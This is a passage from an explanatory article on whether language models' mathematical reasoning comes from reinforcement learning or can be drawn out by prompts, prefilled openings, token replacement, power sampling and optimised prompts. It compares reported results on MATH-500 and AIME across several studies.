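This is strong evidence against the claim that no prompt could match the training, at least for these models on this test. A prefill isn't an instruction, but anyone who controls the model's input can supply one. However, Wang and colleagues found no prefill that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison may also overstate how well the prefill does against reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports 84.9% on MATH-500 for OLMo-3 7B after the released zero-RL recipe, compared with the 78% that the prefill reached.

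### Harder problems and later choices

The opening helped much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps, then tried several ways of changing the base model's output to get the same gain. The table gives results on the 120 AIME problems.

| Change to the base model's output | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
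| Open with "Alright", then use the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| (Trained model, for comparison) | 19.3% | 40.0% |

With token replacement, the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens and the base model sampled the rest. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, compared with 35% for the opening "Alright" alone.

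Replacing a token with a model's most likely one removes randomness at a point where the model may be unsure, whichever model supplies the replacement. Using the trained model's token also brings in that model's choice. The third row of the table separates these two effects. Given the "Alright" opening and its own most likely tokens as replacements, the base model recovered about half of the gain. The rest depended on the trained model's choices.

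Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the base model perform worse. One rule inserted it when the model wrote a heading straight after a formula. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, which gave 6.3% accuracy. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer. Asking a model to reconsider can help after it has completed an answer, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found on MATH-500, but these rules interrupted unfinished reasoning whether or not it contained a mistake. In one successful answer with replaced tokens, "Wait" came just after the model had added 404 and 405, and the model then checked for double counting.

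It's unclear why "Alright" did so much more in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their model was larger, it could write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 8,192, and they trained the comparison version on the easier problems in MATH. Any of these differences could have made the opening word look closer to a replacement for training.

Token replacement also did well with many attempts, solving 67.5% of problems at 256 attempts each, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clearer, but lucky guesses may explain some of it, because AIME answers are easy to hit by luck in 256 attempts and token replacement gave more varied answers than the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing whole answers,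 taking 92% from the trained model and 8% from the base model. This mixture solved only 61.5%, less than token replacement, which combines the models within each answer.

Token replacement is not a substitute for training, because it needs the trained model at every step. It also takes a lot of compute. Generating sixteen answers to each of the 30 problems in one year's exam took 7.3–7.9 GPU-hours, and the test with 256 attempts took about 1,012 GPU-hours. With the same compute, the trained model could have made more attempts.

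### Sampling the answers a model finds likely

Another way to avoid training is to sample differently from the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of writing the entire answer $y$ and $\alpha$ is a number above 1, usually 4. This makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

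Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, but the results can be very different. Suppose that opening A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. Raising the openings' own probabilities to the fourth power compares $0.6^4$ with $0.4^4$, so low-temperature sampling picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole answers:

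$$A: 0.4^4=0.0256\qquad\qquad B: 3\times0.2^4=0.0048$$

It therefore picks A 84% of the time. In effect, it looks ahead to where an opening leads.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the method by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

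$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ as a revision of $y$. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next block. At no point does the algorithm check whether the answer is right.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO achieved. But lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, about three-quarters of power sampling's gain. Power sampling beat GRPO by 10 points on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, mainly because GRPO had hardly improved it.

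Power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of about 679 tokens, the average on MATH-500. The multiple grows with answer length, so at the same settings, an answer of 6,500 tokens, the average for Zhang and colleagues' trained model on AIME problems, would need about 85 times as many. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation and is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard decoding.

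Zhang and colleagues tested the original method on both kinds of problem. On MATH-500 it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, recovering 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains why they found much less improvement than Karan and Du. On the 120 AIME problems, the differences were small enough to be noise. Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 11.7% when it always chose the most likely token.

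The simplest explanation is that the model's high-probability answers are usually right on MATH-500 and usually wrong on the AIME. If a right answer has probability 0.1 and a particular wrong one 0.2, ordinary sampling produces the wrong one twice as often as the right one, and power sampling with $\alpha=4$ produces it 16 times as often. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best strength of sharpening varies between questions, depending on how differently the model scores its right and wrong answers.

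Long answers create further problems for power sampling. It raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text will tend to keep it. Zhang and colleagues also set a higher maximum answer length than Karan and Du but used the same number of blocks, so each stretch of text got fewer revisions.

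A better sampler might not solve this. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers don't come close to the intended distribution and work mainly by selecting likely text. Their simple alternative generates 16 drafts at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most likely. It scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 base model, compared with 70.6% for a recent power sampler. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same base model to match the intended distribution directly, its answers became uselessly short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

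*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes revising mainly at the few points where the model is uncertain, since that is mainly where the power distribution differs from the base model. This is plausible, but when Zhang and colleagues restricted revisions to points where they expected the base and trained models to differ most, accuracy on the AIME stayed at 9.8%.

### Written strategies and optimised prompts

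Prompts can also describe a way of reasoning in detail. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) gave models four "tools" they could call, for understanding the question, recalling related problems, examining the answer, and backtracking. Each tool is another call to the same model with its own prompt. The tools for examining the answer and backtracking provide monitoring and control when called, but the model still has to decide when to call them.

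With the tools, GPT-4.1 rose from 26.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, an early version of o1, but well below the full o1's average of 74%. The tools helped larger models much more than small ones. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 17.2% to 32.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 12.5% to 14.6%. All the open models were instruction-tuned, so the gains don't show what a base model could do. Ebouky and colleagues also let the models generate code, which may account for some of the improvement.

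*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3 8B. Its prompting program has a language model read the results of several attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The program keeps a new prompt if it scores better, and continues to revise any prompt that is the best so far on at least one problem.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA's prompt |
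|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts, about 1,800 to 7,100 per task compared with GRPO's 24,000. Its largest gains were on tasks where a written rule can help a lot. For example, one of its prompts includes the rule that a second search should look for whatever the first one missed. GRPO did clearly better on the AIME, where such general advice is harder to write. Its lead might have been larger with a training run as long as R1-Zero's.

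Good prompts can be learned. Like reinforcement learning, GEPA improves by trial and error against a score, but it stores what it learns in the prompt instead of in the model's parameters. Its success shows that training the parameters is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the base model already contained the strategies that the prompt describes.

Li and colleagues, who compared traces from people and models, tried prompting models that had already learned to reason. They worked out which sequences of reasoning steps were most associated with success on each type of problem, and told the models to follow them. For a dilemma, they told the models to identify the conflicting positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points in accuracy on ill-structured problems overall and 18.8 on dilemmas, but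 weaker models got worse.

The benefit to the strongest models suggests that their training had not taught them to choose the best strategy for such problems. However, a language model graded the responses, so some of the gain may come from a response structure that the grader tended to score higher.

Prompts can therefore replace the training on some tasks. Simple openings matched it on MATH-500, and optimised prompts beat a fairly short GRPO run on several practical tasks. On the AIME, however, GRPO beat GEPA's prompts, and none of the openings and fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried came close to matching the training. Another prompt might still work there, because researchers have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

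### Whether the ability came from reinforcement learning

A prompt can bring out only what a model has already learned, so the successful openings are also evidence against the claim that reasoning begins with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" to OLMo-3's mid-training data, where the word begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces.

To test whether the data caused the effect, the researchers repeated a shortened version of the mid-training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. With ordinary data, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on MATH-500, and in one case the model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, it gave 37.2%, almost the same as "Okay". "Okay" still worked, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. It stopped working only when the researchers also used it to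 label questions in the data. The model then wrote a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17% accuracy, up from 6%, while "Think step by step" gave 15%. A reasoning instruction can therefore work partly because of the text it appeared next to in training, regardless of what its words mean.

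With the right cue, the models in these experiments solved many problems without any reinforcement learning. OLMo-3's ability to reason therefore did not come from reinforcement learning. The same is probably true of Qwen3, since a similar opening works there. Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by steering base models. Fine-tuning on traces can also produce reflective writing without reinforcement learning.

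A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. Zero RL made OLMo-3's use of "wait" a better indicator of planted errors, so it seems to have improved monitoring that the model already had. But that test did not include the base model with an "Okay" opening. If the opening alone made "wait" equally sensitive to errors, a prompt could have produced the same improvement. Wang and colleagues' counts of checking phrases can't settle this, because a model could write those phrases whether or not it had made a mistake.

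### Whether choosing a few tokens well is a skill

Training can teach a model a lot even if it changes only a small share of tokens. In an answer of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 choices, each of which affects the text that follows. Most of these changes probably don't matter. In successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, about three-quarters of the replacements only changed ordinary words, often to a paraphrase.

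Even a few important choices can have a large effect. A base model may be able to make each choice a solution needs but seldom make all of them in one attempt, as in the earlier example of a problem that requires backtracking at three points.

Finding the important positions seems easier than choosing the right token at each one. Zhang and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the base model's output, mainly signs of its confidence. Given one position where training had changed the model's predictions most and one where it hadn't, the predictor told them apart about 97% of the time. The base model's probabilities therefore show where it is unsure, but not which token to write there. The fixed rules failed even though the researchers had based them on where the base and trained models differed.

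Choosing the right token in context is a learned skill, whether the model learned it from reinforcement learning or from traces in its earlier training data. A prompt written in advance can't respond to a mistake the model makes partway through a solution. It can only get the model to work in a way that lets it respond to mistakes itself, as "Okay" seems to do for OLMo-3.

It is less clear whether the skill is meta-reasoning, because a well-chosen token might start a necessary check or just continue the algebra correctly. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2% of the replacements in those successful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this by keeping only the reflective replacements, at the points where the trained model made them, and comparing the results with those of a rule that inserts the same words equally often. If the trained model's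 timing gave much better results, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had taught it when to check its work.
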